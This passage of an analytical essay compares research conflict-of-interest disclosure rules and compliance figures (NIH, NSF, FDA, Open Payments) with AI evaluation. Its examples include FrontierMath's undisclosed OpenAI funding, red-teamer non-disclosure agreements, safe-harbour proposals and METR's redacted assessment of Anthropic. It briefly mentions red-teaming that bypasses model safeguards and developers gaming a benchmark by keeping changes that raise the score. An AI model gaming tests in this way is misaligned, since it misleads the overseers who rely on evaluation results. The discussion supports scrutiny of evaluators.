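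From 2018 NIH also used these forms to look for undisclosed foreign ties. That August its director wrote to more than 10,000 institutions about talent recruitment programmes, through which foreign governments hire scientists who work elsewhere. The letter warned that some researchers with federal grants had not disclosed resources from foreign governments. *Federal Research* (Wright, 2021), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, describes one such programme, China's Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008. It offered scientists in the United States salaries, research funds and laboratory space in return for passing on what they learned in the United States.

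The change of purpose affected what counted as an honest answer. A professor who held an unpaid visiting post in Beijing and went there for two weeks each summer might leave the post out if they thought the agency wanted to know about time and duplicate funding, because it affected neither. An official looking for foreign influence would consider the omission serious. The agencies also disagreed about what the forms were for. Officials at NIH and the Department of Energy told GAO that they used the forms to assess the risk of foreign influence, while officials at NSF and the Department of Defense said they did not.

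### The complaints about ambiguity

GAO examined the five agencies that accounted for almost 90 per cent of federal research spending at universities. The Departments of Defense and Energy had no agency-wide policy on conflicts of interest. NIH, NSF and NASA had policies that focused on financial interests, but none of the three defined a non-financial conflict or stated that financial interests abroad counted.

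Administrators at one university told GAO that agency staff had interpreted the same requirements differently for different researchers. A researcher at another university could not find a definition of "significant financial interests" on an agency's website. Other researchers did not know whether to list a foreign post under "other affiliations" on the application form, and wanted examples of what to put there. Administrators at six of the 11 universities GAO studied asked for more uniform guidance and forms. Three of the 11 kept separate conflict-of-interest policies to satisfy NIH and NSF.

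The universities' own definitions added to the confusion. All 11 had policies on non-financial conflicts, and eight defined such a conflict as something that interferes with a researcher's duties to the university. Under that definition, a professor who joined a talent programme but still did all their university work might have had nothing to declare. A few university officials recalled that membership used to be prestigious and that researchers mentioned it openly in their publications.

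GAO also held group interviews with 52 lead researchers at eight universities. At six of the eight, the researchers did not know what talent recruitment programmes were or how to recognise one. GAO had chosen people with some of the largest grants at their universities, who presumably knew the rules better than most, but the sample was too small to represent researchers in general.

NSF had already sought advice from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. GAO notes that JASON's report, *Fundamental Research Security* (December 2019), recognised both financial and non-financial conflicts. JASON recommended that NSF treat a failure to disclose either kind as a presumptive breach of research integrity, with consequences like those for scientific misconduct. This harsher penalty makes sense only if researchers can tell what they have to report, but a year later GAO found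 that NSF had still not defined a non-financial conflict.

### Had the duty always existed?

NIH and NSF officials told GAO that their policies already covered foreign financial interests because they required researchers to disclose "all" financial interests. They explained that both policies dated from the mid-1990s, when nobody was worried about foreign influence on research. Candice Wright, who led GAO's work, agreed in Federal News Network's *GAO worried foreign adversaries are getting their hands on NIH-funded discoveries* that this reading was plausible, but she thought the agencies should explicitly mention foreign interests.

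The agencies had the stronger argument about salaries and shares. The Public Health Service rule does not distinguish between a salary from a Chinese university and one from a drug company in New Jersey.

Lecture fees are less clear. The 1995 rule exempted fees for lectures and teaching from any public or nonprofit body, without mentioning country, so a researcher could reasonably have left out a fee from a foreign state university. The 2011 revision limited the exemption to certain American institutions, but it did so by citing a section of the US Code, and a researcher who did not look up that section would not have learned that the exemption excluded foreign universities. When NIH issued a reminder about income from foreign governments and universities in March 2018, the duty to report such a lecture fee was less than six years old.

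Unpaid and honorary posts caused a similar dispute. They bring in no money, so they are not significant financial interests. In July 2019 NIH told grant recipients to list all relevant academic and professional appointments, foreign or domestic, paid or unpaid, including visiting and honorary ones. NIH called this a reminder of existing policy. But if researchers with large grants were still unsure in 2020 where to list a foreign affiliation, the earlier instructions had not made the duty clear.

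Confusion does not explain every failure to disclose. NIH officials told GAO that some researchers readily disclosed money from the Wellcome Trust, a British foundation, but left out money from China, so they evidently knew that foreign funding counted. Some may have thought of a talent programme as a job and not as research funding, but that is a weak excuse for someone who received a salary and a laboratory. All the lead researchers GAO interviewed agreed that people should disclose membership in these programmes. Some talent programme contracts forbade the researcher to tell US agencies. The disclosure terms were much clearer about a second paid job than about an unpaid title or a short visit, where they were unclear.

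### What the 2021 memorandum and the common forms settled

On 14 January 2021, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which required agencies that fund research to set policies on disclosing financial and non-financial conflicts. It also supplied the definition of "conflict of commitment" that GAO had found missing. Such a conflict arises when someone takes on conflicting obligations to several employers or other organisations. The obvious case is promising more working time than a person has, but the definition also covers obligations to share information improperly or to withhold it from an employer or funder.

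The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then issued detailed guidance in January 2022. According to the recommendations list accompanying GAO's *Federal Research*, the guidance covered standard disclosure requirements, penalties for violating them, permanent digital identifiers for researchers, information sharing between agencies, and security programmes at research institutions. By February 2023, more than two years after its report, GAO had closed only the recommendation that the White House issue guidance. The eight addressed to the agencies were still open, though some had been partly met.

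The guidance led to two common forms, one for the biographical sketch and one for current and pending support. NSF adopted them in May 2024 and NIH in January 2026, five years after the memorandum, so applicants to either agency now use the same basic definitions. The forms cover foreign and domestic appointments, paid or unpaid. Researchers must certify that their answers are accurate and complete, and that they do not belong to a "malign" foreign talent programme, a category Congress defined in 2022.

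These changes resolved the questions that the people GAO interviewed had about foreign posts, honorary titles and differing forms, but they did not change the Public Health Service rule. Each university still decides, without official examples, when a fee could "significantly" affect research, and the rule still does not cover non-financial or institutional conflicts.

NSF had objected, telling GAO that its financial conflict policy and its disclosure requirements serve fundamentally different purposes and should stay separate. That is a fair point, since a university can manage a consulting fee and an agency is better placed to spot two grants for the same work. But keeping them separate means researchers still have to report some ties to the university, some to the agency and some to both. Thresholds that differ between agencies add to the burden. Commenters on the 2010 proposal asked HHS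 to align its threshold with those of other agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration, which asked about certain payments from a study's sponsor only above $25,000. HHS replied in the final rule that this was not feasible for the time being, because the agencies' requirements could differ so much in nature, scope and applicability.

### How much of this would reach an AI evaluator

Neither system applies to AI evaluation as such, but the ties described in the previous section show what each would cover. The Public Health Service rule would cover an evaluator's consulting fees and shares, including any holding in a private developer, however small. After the developer went public, an evaluator with $4,000 worth of shares and no other income from the company would have nothing to report. Luke Hewitt's consulting for OpenAI would count for only 12 months after the last payment, though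 contributing to a model can compromise a later evaluation of it for much longer.

The rule covers only individuals and their close families, so it would miss the largest sums. METR's free tokens and the 38 per cent of Transluce's revenue that came from developers' employees went to the organisations. Staff benefit through their salaries, but the rule exempts salaries paid by their own employer. HHS put off the question of institutional conflicts in 2011, and in a field of small nonprofits that omission would matter far more than whether the disclosure threshold is $5,000 or $10,000.

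The application forms would do better on these points. They cover resources that support a researcher's work as well as personal income, so an evaluator would probably have to list free tokens for research. Applicants also list their professional appointments, which should reveal a recent move from a developer to an evaluator. But the funding agency staff who read the forms are concerned with time commitments, duplicate funding and foreign influence, and would not be looking for signs that an evaluator was too close to Anthropic or OpenAI.

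Neither system would require an evaluator to disclose a close friendship with someone at the developer. Job talks, like those one evaluator on METR's autumn assessment was having with Anthropic, would also go unreported until they led to a payment or a position. A rule for AI evaluators could easily include job talks, since they take place on a specific date with a specific employer. Friendship is harder to define, as HHS found when it refused to extend its rule to friends.

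## How many researchers and institutions complied

A compliance rate is the share of reportable funding and affiliations that people declared. An agency that relies on self-reporting cannot count the ones they left out, so many published figures use a different denominator, and some make compliance look much better than it was.

### Why the rate depends on ties nobody declared

Suppose 100 researchers file disclosure forms. Forty of them have a tie they should report, but only 22 report it, and the other 18 write that they have nothing to declare. The university now has 78 forms that list no tie and cannot tell which 18 of them are false. It could truthfully announce that every researcher had filed a form, but it could not work out what share of the ties the forms had captured.

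Now suppose that companies publish a list of everyone they have paid. Comparing the forms with the list shows that 22 of 40 researchers declared their ties, or 55 per cent. But the same comparison also yields more flattering figures:

| What someone might report | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who filed a form | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| Researchers whose form agreed with the companies' list | 82 of 100 | 82% |
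| "Nothing to declare" forms that were true | 60 of 78 | 77% |
| Researchers with ties who declared them | 22 of 40 | 55% |

Only the 55 per cent figure measures how often people report their ties. The 82 per cent figure depends heavily on how many people have no ties. If another 100 such people filed forms, it would rise to 91 per cent, even though the same 18 researchers would still be hiding ties.

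The companies' list may also be incomplete. Suppose it leaves out shares in private firms and so misses ten of the 40 researchers, two who declared their ties and eight who did not. The measured disclosure rate would then be 20 out of 30, or 67 per cent, when the true rate is still 55. Ties missing from the outside record are also the safest to conceal, so an overestimate seems likely.

### NIH loses count

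Universities must report to NIH the financial conflicts they find. The inspector general of HHS, NIH's parent department, asked NIH for every such report from fiscal years 2004 to 2006. NIH produced 438 but could not say how many it had received, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *National Institutes of Health* (2008). Eleven of its 24 grant-making institutes produced none. NIH said that most reports were in the files of individual grants, and that finding them all would mean searching 40,000 to 50,000 files by hand.

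Of the 438 reports that were found, 408 did not describe the conflict, and the rule at the time did not require them to. One university had sent fuller reports in five cases. It said it then sent shorter ones because an NIH officer told it that the fuller reports contained too much information.

A follow-up study, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *How Grantees Manage Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research* (2009), gave an idea of how many reports were missing. NIH had found 225 reports for fiscal year 2006, from 41 institutions. When the inspector general contacted those institutions, 24 of them said they had sent another 235. NIH had therefore found fewer than half of the reports these institutions said they had sent, and 33 of those it found came from a single institution that had sent them by mistake. The inspector general contacted only institutions with at least one surviving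 report, so the study would have missed any whose reports had all been lost.

The institutions knew little more than NIH did. Ninety per cent of them relied entirely on researchers to decide which of their interests were related to their research. Thirty of the 41 said that they verified what researchers told them, but only 19 could document it, and only seven had checked the information behind all of their reports. The documents showed contact with the outside company about only three reports. In two cases, institutions discovered that a researcher had failed to mention something: 386,250 stock options in the company concerned in one case, and in the other, that the grant was paying the researcher's son and an employee of the researcher's own company. Because institutions checked so little, there may well have been more such cases.

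In July 2009 NIH began requiring universities to file these reports online, so it could finally count them, and the 2011 revision made universities describe each conflict. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *NIH Has Made Strides in Reviewing Financial Conflicts of Interest* (2019) gives a total of 2,755 conflicts for fiscal year 2018, affecting 3 per cent of grants. NIH staff asked for more information about 76 of them. Reviewers generally spent five to 30 minutes on a report at two of the three institutes studied, and several hours at the third. Universities had marked 43 conflicts as involving a breach of the rule, so they had to review whether the research was biased. They indicated that they had not completed the review in 25 of those cases, and noted that one was under way in only six of the 25.

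The inspector general did not test whether universities had reported every conflict they should have, so the 3 per cent is only the share of grants with a reported conflict. The other 97 per cent may include grants with unreported conflicts.

A companion audit shows how much the choice of denominator can matter even when nobody disputes the facts. *The National Institutes of Health Has Limited Policies, Procedures, and Controls* (2019), by the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that 1,013 of the 1,875 institutions that needed a conflict of interest policy (54 per cent) had not posted one online as required. NIH replied that those institutions received less than 5 per cent of its research funding. NIH's figure is the better guide to how much federal research was at risk, but a measure weighted by funding would be a poor guide in AI evaluation, where a small nonprofit may write the only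 outside report on a model.

The auditors asked a sample of 90 institutions that had websites but no posted policy to send a copy of their policy. Forty-one either had no policy or did not reply.

### Universities that did not ask

By 2020 officials were more worried about foreign ties. The HHS Office of Inspector General surveyed 773 institutions between October 2020 and January 2021, and 617 replied. Its *Opportunities Exist To Strengthen NIH Grantees’ Oversight* (2022) reports that 428 of those that replied, or 69 per cent, did not require researchers to disclose every kind of foreign interest or support that NIH's rules covered.

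The 69 per cent figure measures gaps in the institutions' own rules, not how many researchers hid anything. A researcher could answer every question on the university's form honestly and still leave NIH uninformed. The institutions reported on themselves, and the inspector general did not verify their answers. They had good reason to look compliant, so the true figure is unlikely to be much lower.

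Non-compliance was most common for shares in private companies. NIH requires disclosure of any such holding, but 277 of 609 institutions did not require researchers to disclose all of their holdings in private foreign companies. Of these, 191 asked about private shares, but only above the dollar threshold they used for public companies. The National Science Foundation does not distinguish between public and private companies, so many universities may have written one rule for both agencies. If so, aligning the two agencies' rules would have prevented much of this non-compliance.

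More than a year after NIH's July 2019 reminder, 273 of the 617 institutions still did not require researchers to disclose all three kinds of foreign support it covered: posts, talent programme membership, and free resources such as laboratory space. Of those, 96 did not require disclosure of any. Institutions that received only conference grants had the worst record, with 26 of 28 having at least one gap in their requirements. One of them told the inspector general that the survey did not apply to it because it received no research funding.

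About a fifth of the institutions relied entirely on what researchers told them and did not look for undisclosed foreign ties. In the previous two years, 15 per cent of the institutions that answered the question had caught someone failing to disclose a foreign financial interest, and 18 per cent had caught someone failing to disclose foreign support. These percentages are a poor measure of researchers' honesty, because institutions that did not look could have missed undisclosed ties.

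More than half of the institutions complained that NIH had not explained how to verify what researchers disclosed. One asked what would count as "due diligence". The inspector general had recommended in 2009 that NIH issue guidance on how to verify disclosures, and made much the same recommendation in 2022.

### What the 2011 revision added and what it cost

The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, asked its members for figures from before and after they had to comply with the revised rule in August 2012. It reported in *Implementing the Regulations on Financial Conflicts of Interest* (2015) that the number of interests researchers disclosed at 56 institutions rose by 45 per cent in a year, from 54,354 to 79,035. The number of conflicts that 66 institutions reported to NIH and its sister agencies rose by only 13 per cent,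 from 880 to 997. Implementing the rule cost 71 institutions $22.6 million, about half of it for staff and most of the rest for capital spending, chiefly software.

The association's final report, AAMC (2020), gave a much smaller rise in disclosed interests, from 53,095 to 63,752 at 53 institutions, or 20 per cent. The AAMC had removed institutions where something else, such as a merger or a change of policy, explained the change. If the two sets of figures differ only because three institutions were removed, disclosures at those three had risen from 1,259 to 15,283 in total, which was more than half of the original increase. The 20 per cent figure is therefore safer to use.

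The AAMC concluded that so few extra conflicts did not justify the burden. Dividing the $22.6 million by the 117 additional conflicts gives about $193,000 for each one, though the two figures come from slightly different groups of institutions. This calculation counts the whole set-up cost against a single year's conflicts, although the software continued to work afterwards. According to the AAMC's final report, average annual running costs fell slightly after the change, from $329,669 to $315,392, which is hard to reconcile with a rise in average staffing from 1.9 to 2.7 full-time posts. The AAMC also represents the institutions that had to pay, and its members wanted a less demanding rule.

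The rise in disclosures cannot show whether researchers became more honest, because the revision also required them to report more kinds of interest. The increase includes both ties the old rule did not cover and ties researchers should already have been reporting. The institutions told the AAMC that they could not separate the effect of the lower threshold from that of the wider scope.

Later data suggest that lowering the threshold revealed few additional conflicts. In 2019, 63 institutions reported 701 new conflicts, of which only 32 were worth between $5,000 and $9,999, the range that the revision had added. The institutions could not put a value on another 342, mainly because the researcher held shares in a private company. Travel made up 37 per cent of all disclosed interests at one institution, but across the whole survey only four conflicts were based on travel alone, all reported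 by a single institution.

The same survey covered the bias reviews that universities must carry out when someone has failed to disclose or manage a conflict in time. Twenty institutions conducted 89 of these reviews in 2019, and none found bias. Some institutions took this as a reason to abolish the reviews. But each university was judging its own research and would have had to report any bias to NIH, so it had a reason not to find any.

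### Checking doctors against payment records

The payments law that Grassley and Kohl campaigned for led to Open Payments, a public federal database in which drug and device companies list what they pay doctors. Researchers can use it to compare a doctor's declarations with a record the doctor does not control, which the university in the example could not do.

*Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* examined disclosures at a surgical society's meetings in 2023 and 2024. Of the 683 authors it covered, 165 had what the study defined as a significant potential conflict, and 82 of those had declared nothing. The study reported that 88 per cent of authors had disclosed appropriately, because it divided the 82 by all 683 authors, including the hundreds with no significant conflict to disclose. Of the 165 who did have one, 83, or about 50 per cent, declared something,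 but 37 of them left out at least one company that had paid them. Only 46 of the 165, or 28 per cent, made a full declaration, though some of the missing payments may have been small.

*Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* reports that 73 of 296 authors had a significant tie and that 37 of those 73 did not disclose it. The paper's headline figure of 12.5 per cent is lower because it counts all 296 authors, including those with no significant tie. The 37 had received an average of $93,056 each, compared with $116,447 among those who disclosed, but the difference was not statistically significant. Few people would forget payments that large, although some may have thought the payments were unrelated to their talk.

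Declarations in medical journals vary even more. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* looked at 56 studies of a surgical implant and found that 149 of the authors were American doctors who had each received more than $100 in total from companies over three years. Only 28 of them (19 per cent) declared a conflict, while 101 stated that they had none and 20 made no statement. By contrast, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars*, which covered drugs for inflammatory bowel disease, found that 89 of 116 authors with relevant payments (77 per cent) had disclosed them fully, 12 had disclosed some and 15 had disclosed none.

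Much of the gap between 19 and 77 per cent is probably due to what each study counted. The bowel disease study looked only at payments relevant to the article. The mesh study used a very low payment threshold, and 54 of its authors who declared nothing had received between $100 and $1,000, which might be a few meals. It would be unfair to treat them like the surgeons who received five-figure sums. But 67 others had received more than $1,000 without declaring it, so small sums account for less than half of the undeclared payments.

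Some studies start from the declarations instead of the payments. *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors* (Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues, 2023) examined 149 doctors who had written guidelines for the American Academy of Ophthalmology and declared no financial ties. Open Payments listed payments to 81 of them, or 54 per cent. The study left out doctors who had declared any ties, so it cannot be used to calculate what share of all paid authors did not disclose their payments.

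*Contemporary Analysis of Inconsistencies Between Physician-reported Disclosures at the AAOS Annual Meeting* (Bovonratwet, Islam and colleagues, 2022) found at least one disclosure mismatch for 482 of 1,380 authors (35 per cent) at the 2019 meeting of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. As with the surgeons' 12 per cent, the rate may have been higher among authors who had payments to declare.

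A mismatch does not always mean that someone concealed a payment. Companies make mistakes, and the Senate inquiries found that some doctors had disclosed more than the companies had. Five authors in the mesh study declared conflicts for which the database showed no payments. A society's form may also cover a different period from the one a study checks. But these problems would have to be very common to explain why half of the surgeons with significant ties declared nothing.

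### Drug trials and foreign gifts

Companies that want to sell a new drug or device must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) financial information about the investigators who ran the trials. *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Investigators' Financial Information* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2009) reports that the forms for the 118 applications the FDA approved in fiscal year 2007 named 29,691 investigators, of whom 206 (0.7 per cent) disclosed a financial interest. It also cites research that found financial interests in medical companies among 23 to 28 per cent of academic researchers.

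The two figures are not directly comparable. The FDA's thresholds are higher, it asks about ties to the company behind the trial, and many trial investigators are practising doctors with no university post. Still, the FDA could not have known whether 0.7 per cent was plausible. It had no complete list of investigators, so it could not tell whether a company had left people out, let alone whether the investigators it did list had left out payments. Forty-two per cent of the applications lacked some of the financial information. In many of these, the company had used a lawful exemption by stating that it had tried and failed to get the information. For 31 per cent of applications, FDA reviewers left no record of looking at the financial information.

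The information also reached the FDA too late to be of much use. Companies had to collect it before a trial began but submitted it only after the trial had ended, when nobody could replace a conflicted investigator. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended earlier submission, but the FDA refused, arguing that the extra work would not be worthwhile. The office's website still listed the recommendation as unimplemented, with an update expected in July 2025.

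Section 117 of the Higher Education Act also requires universities to tell the Department of Education about gifts and contracts from a foreign source worth $250,000 or more in a year. In 2019 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations compared those reports with what universities had received from Hanban, the Chinese government agency behind the Confucius Institutes, which teach Chinese language and culture. Nearly 70 per cent of the universities that had received more than $250,000 from Hanban had not properly reported it. As with Open Payments, comparison with a second set of figures revealed the failure. In April 2025 President Trump ordered stricter enforcement, and that year the department opened investigations into several universities, including Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley.

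### What the better-performing rules had in common

None of these studies compared similar groups under different rules, so they offer only tentative lessons about what makes people comply. The clearest improvement was in NIH's ability to count conflict reports. NIH once didn't know how many it had, but it became able to count them by type because it required every university to describe its conflicts on the same electronic form and kept the results in one place. The FDA's experience suggests that an agency also needs its own list of the people who should file.

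Disclosure also rose when researchers had to report all interests connected with their work and the university judged which ones mattered. The AAMC's figures show an increase of at least 20 per cent, though some of it came from the lower threshold.

An outside record makes it possible to calculate a compliance rate, but it does not ensure compliance. The surgeons who declared nothing in 2023 and 2024 had received payments that anyone could look up, and they may have assumed that nobody would. A society could check each speaker's form against the database before the meeting instead of leaving researchers to do it afterwards. One institution in the 2022 survey went further for reports of other support, with a system that fills in the grants and proposals it already has on record and a researcher who then corrects the list. Researchers cannot omit a recorded grant by forgetting it, because they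 would have to delete it.

AI evaluation has no equivalent of Open Payments, so when an evaluator declares no ties to a developer, outsiders usually have nothing to check the statement against. Developers could provide most of the missing information, since they know whom they have employed, paid or given free tokens. Their list would not include friendships or donations from a developer's staff, so it would have the same weakness as the incomplete list in the example. Without any list, the surgeons' record is a discouraging precedent. If evaluators reported only half of their ties, readers would learn of only about 40 per cent of the ties that matter under a rule that covered four-fifths of them.

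## Contracts that limit what evaluators may disclose

Most of the researchers in the grant record who left out a tie were free to report it. The main exceptions were members of talent programmes whose contracts forbade them to tell US agencies. Contractual limits on disclosure are a more pressing problem in AI evaluation, because developers usually make evaluators sign an agreement before they see confidential models or data. An evaluator who wants to disclose something may be unable to do so without breaking that agreement.

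A contract can bar an evaluator from disclosing its funding or affiliation, the terms of that relationship, or what it found. The FrontierMath contract barred disclosure of the relationship and its terms.

### FrontierMath

The research institute Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch may test any model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

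More than 60 mathematicians contributed and signed non-disclosure agreements. Epoch told them not to email the problems or work on them in shared online editors, in case they leaked and AI companies trained on them. Many of the mathematicians did not know that an AI company was paying for the work, or that it would receive most of the solutions.

Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. It had asked OpenAI for permission to name it as the funder but did not get an answer allowing this in time, so the first versions of the paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath. Earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. Epoch updated the paper that day to thank OpenAI for its support, but did not explain until January 2025, after critics had raised the matter online, that OpenAI owned the problems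 and could see the answers.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised and wrote that, until around the launch of o3, the contract had barred Epoch from revealing who the funder was or that the funder had access to the problems. Besiroglu also wrote that Epoch should have insisted on being open with its contributors.

Epoch AI agreed to OpenAI's requirement that it keep OpenAI's name secret, but it acknowledged that the contract never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It told a few of them and not others, so many mathematicians did not know that the work had industry funding. Some of them might have refused the work if they had known.

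Readers of the o3 announcement also lacked information they needed to judge the model's FrontierMath score. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally promised not to train its models on the problems. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, because outsiders could not easily check it. A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it, by running each new version of a model on the problems and keeping the changes that raise the score. OpenAI's competitors could not do this with FrontierMath. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. Epoch was preparing 50 problems for this test, and OpenAI would receive only the questions.

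When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch measured its score at about 10 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent OpenAI had reported. The gap is not evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different model in December and had probably let it use more computing power. But it shows why readers of OpenAI's figure needed to know that the company also owned the test.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publicly disclose both without being asked. It seems to have kept the second promise with its next, even harder set of problems. In 2025 it stated that OpenAI had commissioned them and that Epoch was withholding the solutions to 20. OpenAI still owned the problems, but readers could now take its role into account when interpreting scores.

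### What red-teamers sign

An individual red-teamer has much less bargaining power than Epoch. When OpenAI invited outside experts to join its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it offered to pay them for each project but warned that the projects would often require non-disclosure agreements or stay confidential indefinitely. Members could still publish their other research. The *Financial Times* reported that year that OpenAI had paid about $100 an hour to most of the GPT-4 testers the newspaper interviewed.

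An evaluator's tie to a developer can be public even under these agreements. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the safety document published with the model, named the outside experts and noted that taking part was not an endorsement of the company's plans. But red-teamers lose control over their findings, because they report flaws to the developer, which decides whether to fix them and how to describe them in public. If the system card makes a serious flaw sound trivial, the person who found it may be the only outsider who knows, and may have agreed not to say so.

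Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A red-teamer often works on a model that the company has not announced, and a list of working attacks would be useful to criminals. Both reasons weaken over time, since the company eventually releases the model and may fix the flaws. Researchers who find security holes in ordinary software commonly give the maker a fixed period, often 90 days, before they publish, but an indefinite confidentiality agreement gives the developer no such deadline.

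People who test a public model without a contract must still accept the developer's terms of service. These often forbid users to get around the model's safeguards, which is largely what red-teaming tries to do. A developer that objects can close the account and end the research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen after he published images showing that its model could closely reproduce stills from well-known films.

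### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow set rules for reporting what they find. Many companies already make this promise to people who look for security holes in their software. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would also promise not to suspend the model testers' accounts.

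The promise not to suspend researchers' accounts is harder to keep, because a tester who asks a model how to make a nerve agent types the same words as someone who wants to make one, and an automatic filter cannot tell them apart. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, and that suspended researchers should be able to appeal to someone independent. Vetting would work well for professors but less well for the talented amateurs who find many of the attacks.

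After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection for security research to some research on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. It protects researchers only if the company whose system they are testing has chosen to adopt it.

A safe harbour does not protect a red-teamer who has signed a non-disclosure agreement, because the legal risk comes from the agreement itself. It helps people without a contract, who therefore see only the public model. Evaluators who want internal access to a developer still have to negotiate what they may publish.

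### How developers control what evaluators publish

春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis under the arrangement that began in October. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in set categories, and METR may say whether it thinks the redactions are justified. Anthropic said it keeps some information private because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

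METR has worked under several other arrangements, which differ in how much readers can learn about what was left out. For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what had been removed and said the removals had not affected the conclusions.

METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic could edit. An edit is harder to detect than a redaction because it leaves no gap in the text. As a safeguard, the final wording needed METR's approval, and METR told readers about the arrangement at the top of the page.

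For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR prepared a private report for each of the four developers covered, and each company had to approve the non-public evidence before it could be published. Under this arrangement, evidence stays private if the company does nothing, whereas a company with only a right of redaction must act to keep it private.

Developers also choose what to include in their own risk reports, so they can avoid disputes over redactions by leaving information out. When Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, METR (2026) read the unredacted report and judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned a report from February 2026, METR had no specific redactions to judge and did not assess whether Anthropic had been right to leave out non-public evidence.

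### The November 2026 redactions

METR's autumn assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was the hardest test of these rights. According to Bot Mutiny, METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

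METR states that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" in the published assessment. Read literally, this could include almost anything an evaluator learns inside a company, even a finding that an unreleased model is dangerous. In practice, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

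METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

One particularly awkward gap is the analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic removed, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, and this conclusion may matter more than its estimate of how fast progress is now. Readers can compare that estimate with public benchmark scores, but they have little with which to check the conclusion about bottlenecks.

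Even so, the assessment gave the public information that an evaluator without access could not have provided. In August Anthropic had reported publicly that AI was making its research much faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

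### The arguments over the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster. The second reason goes beyond protecting trade secrets, because anyone who fears that AI companies are moving too fast has a reason not to publish details that could speed them up.

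The same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. An outsider cannot tell whether a particular passage was removed because it was dangerous or because it was commercially valuable, and Anthropic, which benefits from the secrecy, decides how far it extends. METR reported Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it, and warned that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

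Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish their evidence. Outside scientists will always have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, Cotra argues, but they should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and a developer can choose the friendly one. Published evidence also lets competing developers learn from each other's safety work, which they find hard to share privately.

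Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property, so the disagreement with Anthropic is about how much to withhold. Outsiders cannot settle it without seeing the disputed passages. Cotra's argument about judging the evaluators is especially relevant here, because METR has disclosed social ties to people at AI companies, and those ties matter more to a reader when METR can publish less evidence. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the alternative was no assessment.

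Anthropic has since withheld the evidence from a British parliamentary committee as well as from the public. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked for the full version on 27 November, and Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, repeated that the information could accelerate other developers, and accepted that leaving it out "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

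Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, recognised the case for keeping commercial secrets out of print but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in confidence. Byrne is right about the reason White gave, because a committee that reads a document privately does not speed up a rival laboratory. Anthropic could have objected that committees sometimes leak, or that their members lack the expertise to assess training data, but White raised neither objection in the letter. To address these concerns, members could read the document under supervision without keeping a copy, and could bring a technical adviser. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to go further and subpoena the full assessment from Anthropic.

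### Which secrecy is defensible

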